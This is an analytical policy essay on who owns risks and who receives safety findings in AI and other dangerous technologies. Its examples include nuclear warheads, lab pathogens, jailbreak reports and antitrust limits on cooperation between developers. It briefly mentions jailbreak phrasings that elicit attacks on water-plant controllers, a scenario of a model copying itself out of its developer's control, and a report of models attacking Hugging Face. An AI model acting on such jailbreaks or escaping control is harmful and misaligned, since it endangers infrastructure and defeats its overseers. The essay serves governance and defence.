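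Peurifoy's chief worry by then was the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile on alert bombers. In February 1988 he invited Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programmes, to arrange a visit by the council. Wade didn't reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, took the matter to the department's under secretary, who agreed that it was serious and named Wade to deal with it. A year later Welber signed another letter. The draft had been for the under secretary, but to keep relations good Welber softened it and sent it to Wade, who again didn't reply.

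The deadlock broke by chance when Senator John Glenn, who was campaigning for a colleague, stopped at Sandia in April 1989, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise it with the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins. In May 1990 the Washington Post reported the dispute. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert in June and made the decision permanent in December, sixteen years after Fowler had named the same warhead in his letter.

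That December, a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell published the review Congress had requested, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). It found that 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system and that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after people learned of them.

Sandia knew of the risk but depended on the Pentagon to act on it. Each refit competed with new weapons that the Pentagon wanted, and until 1989 nobody with power over the Pentagon insisted on an answer. Officials considered giving the Pentagon sole charge in 1975, but decided to keep a second, civilian judgment on safety. They were probably right, because a laboratory inside the Pentagon would have found it even harder to press the warning.

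The Drell panel also kept both departments responsible, and tried to change how they handled disagreements. It wanted the Energy Department's representative to chair the council whenever it discussed safety. Joint "red teams" that excluded the weapon's developers would look for faults and could take unresolved disputes to both secretaries. In a dispute, those who called a weapon safe would bear the burden of proof.

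Stevens spent his career on Sandia's side of this dispute, and admits that others could tell the W69 story differently. But a joint study by the two departments in July 1990 supported the engineers' view of that missile. The Pentagon's preference for waiting also worked eventually, because retiring old weapons did much to resolve the panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. In the meantime, crews and nearby towns remained exposed to the risk.

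### Two regulators for dangerous germs

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may hold, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees those that sicken people, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees those that attack animals and plants. The two agencies share oversight of those that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax, according to CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*. This split follows the expertise rule, which makes sense for deciding how dangerous a germ is.

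This arrangement works less well for what the two halves share. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme after several laboratory lapses, including an Army facility's shipments of live anthrax spores to dozens of other laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) criticised the programme for letting some agencies oversee their own laboratories, a possible conflict of interest. GAO found shortcomings in all five areas it examined, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs*.

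Inspectors also got tasks outside their training. The Express Tribune reported that one USDA specialist in physical security had to inspect ventilation systems, which help keep germs inside the building. When the CDC reviewed its half of the programme in 2015, its reviewers wrote recommendations that affected both halves before involving the USDA's office.

GAO made 11 recommendations, including an assessment of the programme's risks and conflicts of interest and a joint plan for hiring and training inspectors. Both agencies' parent departments agreed with many of them. A joint plan still needs one person responsible for it, because training and inspection schedules are not specific to germs that infect people or germs that infect cattle. An independent agency would solve the conflict of interest more thoroughly, but only Congress could create one.

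### The coronavirus hybrid in Boston

In October 2022, Boston University researchers reported on why the omicron variant of the coronavirus was relatively mild. They had combined omicron's spike, the structure that juts out of the virus, with the rest of an older variant. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice in one experiment, while omicron alone killed none (Gillum and Vogel, 2022). The university replied that its scientists had made the virus less dangerous, not more (GBH News, *Boston University defends COVID-19 research, calling criticism inaccurate*, 2022). Both statements can be true, because the first compares the hybrid with omicron and the second compares it with the older variant.

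The dispute soon turned to who should have reviewed the work. The paper credited the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as a funder. NIH said the institute had neither paid for the experiments nor reviewed them. The university said it had used its own money and so had no duty to notify NIH, although its scientists had federal grants for related research. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the university's safety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the experiments. Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that the team's director conceded the guidelines were not completely clear and called it "a murky world".

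On October 20, Lauer (2022), an NIH deputy director, asked the university why the authors had cited five NIH grants. Waters (2022), who oversaw research at the university, answered five days later that the authors should have left out three of them. The other two, for equipment, belonged in the paper.

That settled a bookkeeping question about grants, which had no bearing on how dangerous the virus was. Under the possession rule, the university owned the risk, and the city reviewed the work as an outside check. But an escaped virus could spread beyond the city, and no federal body had to decide in advance whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

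The US government has since tried to change the rules while still relying on funding to enforce them. A May 2024 White House policy asked research institutions and funding agencies to screen a wider range of pathogen research. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, until a new policy was ready. He gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

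The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Trump's order also called for a strategy on research without federal money, the gap the Boston dispute had exposed. A laboratory planning such work in late 2026 should therefore find out which rules are in force rather than assume that the 2024 policy still applies. It should also get its funder's decision in writing, even if the funder pays only for the equipment.

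### The safety board Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. A joint board was reasonable because OpenAI knew the models best, while Microsoft ran them on its servers and put them into its products.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed that it had run the test without approval. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

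OpenAI's independent directors found out by accident when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025).

Nobody has reported serious harm from the Indian test, and a small trial before a worldwide launch can be a sensible precaution. But the board did badly as the owner of the risk, because it did not know the test was happening and Microsoft could start without its review. A shared board needs control over something the deploying company needs, such as the access key that lets a server run the model. If it can't have that control, the contract should name one executive who answers for any launch that skips the review.

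### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause but adds conditions, including that OpenAI first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

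Meta made a related promise to stop development if it could not reduce a danger enough, but only where its model would "uniquely enable" the threat. The promise may not apply if a rival's model already enables the same threat.

There is a serious argument for such clauses. If a criminal can already get help with a pathogen from an unprotected model, a second developer's refusals protect hardly anyone and may still turn away honest biologists. Customers may also leave for the careless developer, which would give it more money and influence over the industry. Under pressure, a developer might abandon a promise that ignores all this, whereas a published exception at least lets outsiders know when to expect a change. Mengesha grants that Anthropic's clause is conditional and transparent in the way he recommends, but objects that it relaxes a commitment and does nothing to reduce the harm.

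Risks that each developer considers small can add up when several developers reason the same way. In an invented example, one careless developer's model creates a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. Each of five rivals estimates that dropping its own safeguards would add only 1 percentage point, because criminals already have the first model. All five consider that small and drop their safeguards. The chance is now 9 percent, and the five together have added more risk than the developer whose behaviour they used as an excuse.

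The five developers may also find it hard to restore their safeguards. Even if the careless developer repairs its model, each of the five can still point to four others without safeguards, so the condition in its policy is still met. Stelling and colleagues warn in general terms that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

Each developer in the example is responsible for one percentage point, but nobody is responsible for the 9 percent. Anthropic tried to address this by promising that, if it ever used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. That leaves the problem to a government that has an official to designate dangerous hacking models but none to designate dangerous biological ones, as the map in the previous section showed.

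A modest fix would make it harder for a developer to invoke the clause alone. Before relaxing any safeguards, the developer would notify a named outside body, which would add up the effects of all such decisions and publish the total. The developer would also set a date on which the safeguards return unless it makes a new case for relaxing them. Companies revise these policies, so outsiders should check the latest text.

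### Lead agencies and a registry of plans

Naming a lead agency is a well-tried way for governments to stop a risk from falling between agencies. In the United States, each critical infrastructure sector has a lead agency that brings the sector's owners and operators together through standing channels. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, leads on water.

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed copying this for AI. Developers, government testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinating office in the Commerce Department. The office would sort the reports and send them to working groups, each led by the agency that knows the subject. For instance, the Energy Department's nuclear security arm would lead on AI and nuclear weapons. Reports of threats that could kill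 hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council. They estimated that handling between 100 and 1,000 reports would take 15 staff and $8 million a year.

No agency clearly owned the response to particular AI threats, and the plan was meant to fill that gap. It relied on reporting duties in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even with new reporting duties, a lead agency would own only part of the problem. It could call a meeting and make sure everyone had read the finding, but it couldn't make a developer withdraw a model unless Congress gave it more power.

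Mengesha proposes something that asks less of the law, a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would run it, and it would work like this:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them. A plan says what would trigger action, what the filer would then do and what resources it has set aside.
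3. The registry puts the plans side by side, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes. Many people could read the scenarios, but only the parties involved and the authority would see the plans.
4. Drills and actual incidents show which plans fail, and the panel updates the library.

To make the plans credible, the authority could reward good ones with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A filer might also post a bond and forfeit it if the trigger in its plan occurred and the filer did nothing. A first version could work without these incentives, using only a set of scenarios, some willing filers, a reviewer and regular exercises.

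The side-by-side comparison is the most useful part because it would show whether two companies each expected the other to cut off a stolen account, or whether five developers all planned to relax their safeguards as soon as one rival did.

Mengesha lists several ways the registry could fail. The scenarios may be too narrow to catch a new kind of danger or too broad to prepare for. Organisations may file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, and treat filing as preparation. Companies could press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, while agencies could press for ones that expand their powers.

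Someone also has to decide whether a bond's trigger has been met. If that depends on the filer's private tests, the filer can avoid the penalty by testing less. Plans also leave open who acts if the author fails to do what was planned. A registry should therefore ask filers to name the risk owner and whoever takes over if the owner fails.

### An ownership table for one invented finding

Suppose a CAISI tester finds a phrasing that gets an AI model to write working attacks on a controller used to run pumps in water plants. A developer called Alder trained the model, which customers can also reach through Birch, a cloud company. Larch makes the controller.

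CAISI found the problem but owns none of the risks, because it can't block the phrasing, close an account or repair the controller. It must tell Alder and CISA the same day. Each owner then has 24 hours to act or to explain in writing why it won't. If an owner does neither, the decision passes to whoever is listed in the last column.

The table splits the finding into six risks. The phrasing may also work on other companies' models, so each developer owns that risk for its own model. No one owns the combined danger from all the models that stay unprotected. The parties should leave that risk's owner blank rather than name a body that can only hold meetings, and send the table to Congress and the White House, which could name an owner.

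| Risk | Owner | Hears of it from | Can do alone | Pays | Answers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers use the phrasing on Alder's own service | Alder's head of safeguards | CAISI | Block the phrasing or withdraw the model | Alder | Alder's chief executive |
| Customers use it through Birch | Birch's head of cloud security | Alder | Suspend accounts or stop serving the model | Birch | Birch's chief executive |
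| The flaw in the controller has no fix | Larch's head of product security | CISA | Write and release a fix | Larch | Larch's chief executive |
| A water plant runs without the fix | The manager of that plant | Larch | Install the fix or disconnect the controller | The water utility | The utility's board |
| The phrasing works on another developer's model | That developer's head of safeguards | Alder, through the Frontier Model Forum | Test the model and block the phrasing | That developer | That developer's chief executive |
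| Several models stay unprotected and the dangers add up | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |

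## Deciding which findings to share, and with whom

One finding usually has several audiences. In the water-plant example, Larch needs the working attack to repair its controller, while a plant manager needs only a warning to disconnect the controller until the fix arrives. The attack is an *information hazard*, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, so CAISI should send it to as few people as the repair requires.

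Whoever holds a finding can work through four questions:

1. Who can act on it? The table of risk owners gives most of the names. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add conditions for a government recipient: it should be able to keep the information secure, understand it, respond with its own resources and legal authority, and act impartially. CAISI, for example, lacks the legal authority.
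2. What would a leak cost? That depends on how much a hostile reader would learn beyond what is already public, and on how many people hold the finding. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, ten recipients make a leak about 10 percent likely, and a hundred make it 63 percent likely. Silence has a cost too, because an attacker may discover the same thing alone.
3. Would a less detailed version do? *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends describing a model's training only in outline, unless the training method is causing the problem. It also urges caution with elicitation techniques, the tricks testers use to bring out a model's dangerous skills, especially if they took expertise or long experiments to develop.
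4. How long should everyone else wait? Usually until the owner has had time to fix the problem, with a date set in advance so that the owner can't stall. Many findings about pathogens have no fix, and for those the date should bring a fresh decision instead of automatic publication.

Software security developed a similar practice after years of problems. Researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and software makers sometimes denied that the flaws existed, according to an essay published by Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute think tank. From the late 1980s, coordinating centres helped establish the practice now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the maker gets time to repair the flaw before the public hears of it.

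Whoever holds a finding can share it with more people later but can't take it back from those who have read it. This favours starting with a short list of recipients, as long as it includes everyone who must act on the finding.

### Five tiers of recipients

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, sort safety information by subject. Details of how a developer trains and deploys its models would go only to government. Test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous skills and descriptions of safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts. They concede that the two groups overlap. For example, a technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard and also makes the model more capable.

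A tester who has drawn a complete recipe for a pathogen out of a model shouldn't send it to every developer, so the scheme needs narrower tiers as well:

| Tier | Who receives the finding | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | A flaw that operators have already repaired, or a model's overall score on a hacking test |
| Participants | Developers that share findings of their own, and vetted experts | A type of phrasing that defeats refusals, without the exact words |
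| Repairers | The bodies that have to fix the problem | An unrepaired flaw in Larch's controller, with the attack that exploits it |
| Government | Cleared staff at an agency that can respond | The training plan for a coming model and the hacking skill its developer expects |
| Named individuals | A few people on a written list | A full set of steps for making a virus spread more easily |

One finding can have different versions in different tiers at the same time. Alder gets the exact phrasing, other developers get enough detail to test their own models, and the public gets a summary once Larch's fix is in place.

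Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity for the participants' tier, under which only developers that contribute findings receive them. Developers that share would then get something in return, which they did not in the payoff example in the first section. But a developer that contributes nothing would also miss warnings, and its customers could still use the phrasing to attack a water plant. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer whose model may be affected, while reciprocity governs the routine exchange.

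### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers hold the same dangerous finding, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of *N* unselfish agents estimates an action's value to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a chance *p* of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

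Suppose six developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a finding, whether it is a dangerous one that looks safe or a useful one that looks dangerous. The result depends heavily on who may publish:

| Rule | A dangerous finding gets out | A useful finding stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one developer may publish | 47% | 0.0001% |
| Four of the six must agree | 0.13% | 1.6% |
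| All six must agree | 0.0001% | 47% |

The 47 percent in the top row is 1 − 0.9^6. The bottom row has the same figure because, when each developer has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, so nearly half of the useful findings stay hidden. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example.

A vote of four out of six does well on both counts, but only if the developers make their mistakes independently. They may not, since they hire from the same universities and run many of the same tests. Suppose each developer still errs 10 percent of the time, but in 5 percent of cases a flawed test misleads all six. The chance that at least one developer acting alone would publish a dangerous finding falls from 47 to 31 percent, but the chance that the vote lets it through rises from 0.13 to 5 percent.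 Adding a seventh developer that relies on the same test would hardly help, so it would be much better to add a biologist who checks the finding by another method.

Another practical drawback of voting is that the people deciding whether to spread information may have to see it first, a problem Bostrom and colleagues point out for discussion in general. To limit this exposure, one named person at each developer could vote on a description that leaves out the dangerous details.

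A developer that can't consult the others should imagine that it is the only one in favour of publishing, and ask what the rest may have noticed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious it should be. In their example, the true value of acting and the error in each agent's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one agent can act, it should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

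*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, notes that they concede history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Their own cases give it mixed support. In one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and so set off Britain's atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

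The argument for letting one party disclose a finding against the majority's wishes is persuasive for warnings, because an employee who reveals that a model is dangerous may be right when the majority has a commercial reason to keep quiet. The argument is much weaker for a pathogen recipe, which nobody can retract once it is published. A vote should therefore decide whether to share the hazardous details of a finding, but any developer should remain free to say that a danger exists.

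### How shared safety knowledge can raise risk

In a race between developers, a finding that helps all of them can also put them all in more danger, because it changes how fast they go. The voting example doesn't cover this case, because each finding in it is either useful or dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that it avoids a disaster that ruins everyone. The teams' *enmity* measures how much each minds losing. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

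For two teams with an enmity of 1 and skill between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both teams' skill. A team that doesn't know its rank gains too little from cutting precautions to justify the risk, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows exactly how much caution it has to give up to stay ahead.

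Armstrong and colleagues modelled information about capabilities, not the sharing of safety techniques. They suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity, which always lowers the danger in their model. The lesson for someone sending a safety finding to rivals is to remove test scores and launch dates that the rivals don't need. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* also warns that results shared before a launch could alert competitors and make them rush their own launches. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing.

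More recent models favour openness. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and each can hold back because it would see the other pull ahead and could respond. If capabilities stay hidden until a firm releases its product, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other notices, so restraint is harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so developers would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a dangerous stretch of development that takes three developers 18 months when they race would take 69 months with immediate disclosure. Gan concedes that real disclosure comes late, leaves out private research and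 reaches foreign rivals.

These results conflict mainly because the teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and can't react to one another. Real developers react constantly, which favours the newer models. But those models describe prompt, mutual disclosure, so a single test score that one developer lets slip to one rival is closer to the 2013 model.

Safety techniques raise a different problem, called *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models rival states that can deploy a technology before they know how to control it. While the rivals are holding back from the riskiest version, making that version safer may tempt them to use it. This can cancel some or all of the safety improvement, or even make the overall risk higher than before.

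In a hypothetical example, developers share a technique that cuts the danger per unit of speed by 30 percent, where speed is how quickly they release more capable models. They feel safer, so they go 50 percent faster. The danger per month then rises by 5 percent, because 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05.

The example assumes that danger grows in proportion to speed, that nothing else limits the developers' speed, and that they speed up by more than about 43 percent, since any smaller increase would leave them safer than before. The result also depends on the period over which risk is counted. If the danger ends at some milestone, developers moving 50 percent faster reach it in two-thirds of the time, and the total risk before the milestone falls by 30 percent.

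Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which explains a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others, notes that seat belts and bicycle helmets lose some but not all of their benefit when people respond by taking more risks. Safety improvements raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and this outcome is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". They help most where companies already push performance as far as they can, because those companies have little room to become more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, unsafe choices did not differ significantly between treatments with maximum personal risks of 0.6 and 0.9, so those participants, at least, responded little to the size of the risk.

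Sharing safety techniques should therefore be the default. The case for delay is strongest when an improvement is small and concerns something that everyone has so far refused to deploy. Even then, the holder can attach a condition to sharing it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leader can sometimes reduce risk by sharing discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies contains no such condition. As Gan notes, it sets up safety audits but no limit on speed.

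### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 a researcher on Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about weaknesses that became known as Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. This leaves traces that a malicious program can use to work out passwords and other data it isn't allowed to read. At least one of the weaknesses affected nearly every computer and smartphone then in use.

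The companies kept the flaws secret for about seven months while they prepared fixes with Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and developers of Linux, a free operating system that runs much of the internet. They planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and guessed the reason, and the news came out six days early. Smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the press.

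Intel did not warn US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team (since absorbed into CISA), about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws before they became public in January 2018. In February, Intel told Congress that it had not done so because nobody had seen signs of an attack. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Intel told some customers beforehand, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The Chinese government could therefore have learned of the flaws before the American government, though no evidence emerged that it did.

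Intel chose whom to tell based on who could make repairs. That was sensible but too narrow, because US-CERT, though it couldn't redesign a processor, could have prepared advice for hospitals and federal agencies, which instead had to react within hours. The companies also had good reason to be wary of governments, since an intelligence agency might use an unrepaired flaw instead of helping to fix it. Warning one named official a few weeks before the announcement, without the technical details, would have addressed most of that concern.

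### Who gets Claude Mythos

When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, it had to choose who would receive a tool that produces thousands of findings. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to those who could repair the problems it found, and Anthropic alone decided who qualified.

The Aspen Digital essay objects to this kind of arrangement in general, without naming Mythos. Its authors are four employees of Comcast, an American cable and internet company. No developer, they argue, knows all the technology in power grids, phone networks and factories, so whole sectors may go without protection. Firms that don't get access can't tell whether the developer judged them a low priority or simply had better relations with their competitors, who may now win customers by being more secure. The authors want public rules on five points:

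- who is eligible
- what participants owe in return, such as secure handling and sharing what they learn
- in what order access widens
- who coordinates the process
- who writes and enforces the rules

Comcast's employees have an interest in the matter, because the company runs the kind of network whose owner would like early access, but the objection is still a good one. Anthropic's best defence is that no public process existed in April, that every month of waiting would have left flaws open, and that a company that chooses its own partners can also cut them off. Letting the government choose wouldn't remove the discretion, because the White House has kept its own framework for trusted partners secret.

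A developer could get most of the benefit of both approaches by picking the first partners itself, publishing its criteria within a fixed time such as 30 days, and letting rejected operators appeal to someone outside the company.

The unilateralist's curse also limits what any restricted release can achieve. Anthropic's restraint protects the public only until another developer with a similar model decides that a general release is safe. The restriction mainly gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how many flaws they repair in that time.

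### METR's redacted review of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about eleven weeks, Anthropic had given METR training data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI use, though with much uncertainty.

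Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

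McCandlish's second reason fits the race models. The public learned how fast Anthropic was moving, which helps governments and rivals judge whether restraint is working, but not the methods, which would mainly help others speed up. That is a sensible place to divide a finding between tiers. But some of what Anthropic removed bears directly on the forecast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but outsiders have to take that conclusion on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

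KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell whether a given deletion protected the public or the business. Redactions can be more limited. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that nothing important to the report's conclusions had been withheld except where the report said so.

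A less detailed version of a finding can mislead readers. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under two, described as more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Leaving out the uncertainty protected no secret a rival could have used. A shortened finding should keep the conclusion and the doubts about it, and drop only the details that could do harm.

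Anthropic could also have labelled each deleted passage as commercial or hazardous and set a date for reviewing the deletion. Better still, a second evaluator could read the full text and state publicly whether the deleted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

### The complaint about unpublished safety research

Critics inside and outside the industry complain that developers keep safety research to themselves when it could protect everyone. A safeguard that only one developer knows about protects only that developer's customers, while other developers spend months rediscovering it or go without. University researchers also can't check the work for mistakes if they haven't seen it.

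Developers sometimes have better reasons to withhold findings than cost and embarrassment. A precise description of a safeguard can show attackers how to get around it, and a training method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, as Kolt and colleagues observe. Sharing findings privately with other developers, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, avoids the bad publicity and gives attackers much less help. However, it excludes universities, and competition lawyers may want to vet it.

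Nobody outside the companies can tell how much research they hold back, so the complaint about withholding is hard to assess. It is most convincing for failed safeguards, near misses, and test methods that contain nothing dangerous, because sharing these can save other developers effort or help them avoid an accident, with little disadvantage to the developer that shares. It is least convincing for the exact wording of an attack.

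Each developer could keep a register of the safety findings it withholds, listing each finding's subject, the reason for withholding it, who has seen it and when the decision will be reconsidered. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy would read a random sample of entries and publish how many of the reasons were valid. The reviewer could also compare the register with the developer's internal test records to identify findings missing from it.

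## Making the exchange lawful

A developer that wants to warn its rivals about a *jailbreak*, a phrasing that gets a model to drop its refusals, usually needs its lawyers' permission. The lawyers tend to worry most about antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to. They also have to consider trade secrets, public-records requests, classified information, export controls and lawsuits, and an antitrust exemption wouldn't remove any of those.

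### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Competition should give customers lower prices, better products and more choice, and rivals who coordinate can take those away. Section 1 applies only to agreements, including unwritten ones, so a company that shelves a product on its own does not violate it.

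Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, deciding whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

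It would be illegal for three developers to agree to charge at least $20 a month for their chatbots, even if they spent the extra money on safety. If the same three built a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge together, a court would examine the test's effect on competition, which is probably very small.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general, customers and rival companies can sue too. Private plaintiffs can collect three times the damage they suffered. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that sharing a warning will end in a lost lawsuit over $1 billion in damage. The developer would owe $3 billion if it lost, so the expected cost is $3 million, and the warning mainly benefits its rivals. Lawyers may therefore refuse an exchange that they believe is legal.

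### From jailbreak reports to a common slowdown

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines four antitrust concerns about cooperation on safety: limits on output, price fixing, market division and the exchange of sensitive information. They put common forms of cooperation in roughly this order:

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
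| Swapping jailbreak reports | Low | Each developer stays free to price, improve and release its models as it likes |
| Joint testing | Low to moderate | The same applies, but access to an unreleased model can reveal a rival's plans |
| Common release standards | Moderate | Courts usually weigh standards by their effects, but a joint promise to withhold any model that fails one limits output |
| Agreement to slow development | High | Competitors agree to supply less, or to supply it later |

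Sensitive information is the main concern in the first two rows. A jailbreak report that mentions a launch date, a pricing plan or a customer's name could help rivals coordinate without an explicit agreement. Engineers can still use the report without these details, and removing them also helps to avoid speeding up a race.

Developers could fix prices with good intentions. Two developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford safety research. Courts would treat that agreement like any other price fixing.

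Market division is also easy to avoid once people can recognise it. For example, two developers can't agree that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers. Dividing up research, so that one studies pathogens and the other hacking, seems much safer, though Felstead warns that even informal specialisation may look suspicious if it reduces competition between the companies' products.

### Agreements to pause

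Limits on output are the hardest problem because a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop supplying something. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test models for dangerous capabilities, and when one model fails, all of them stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on who makes the promise:

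- Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure. There is no agreement, so the risk is small. OpenAI paused part of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could well call this a restriction on output and condemn it per se.
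- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure by its own model or a rival's. One company's failure still holds back another's product, but an independent auditor with objective tests gives the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it aren't conspiring.

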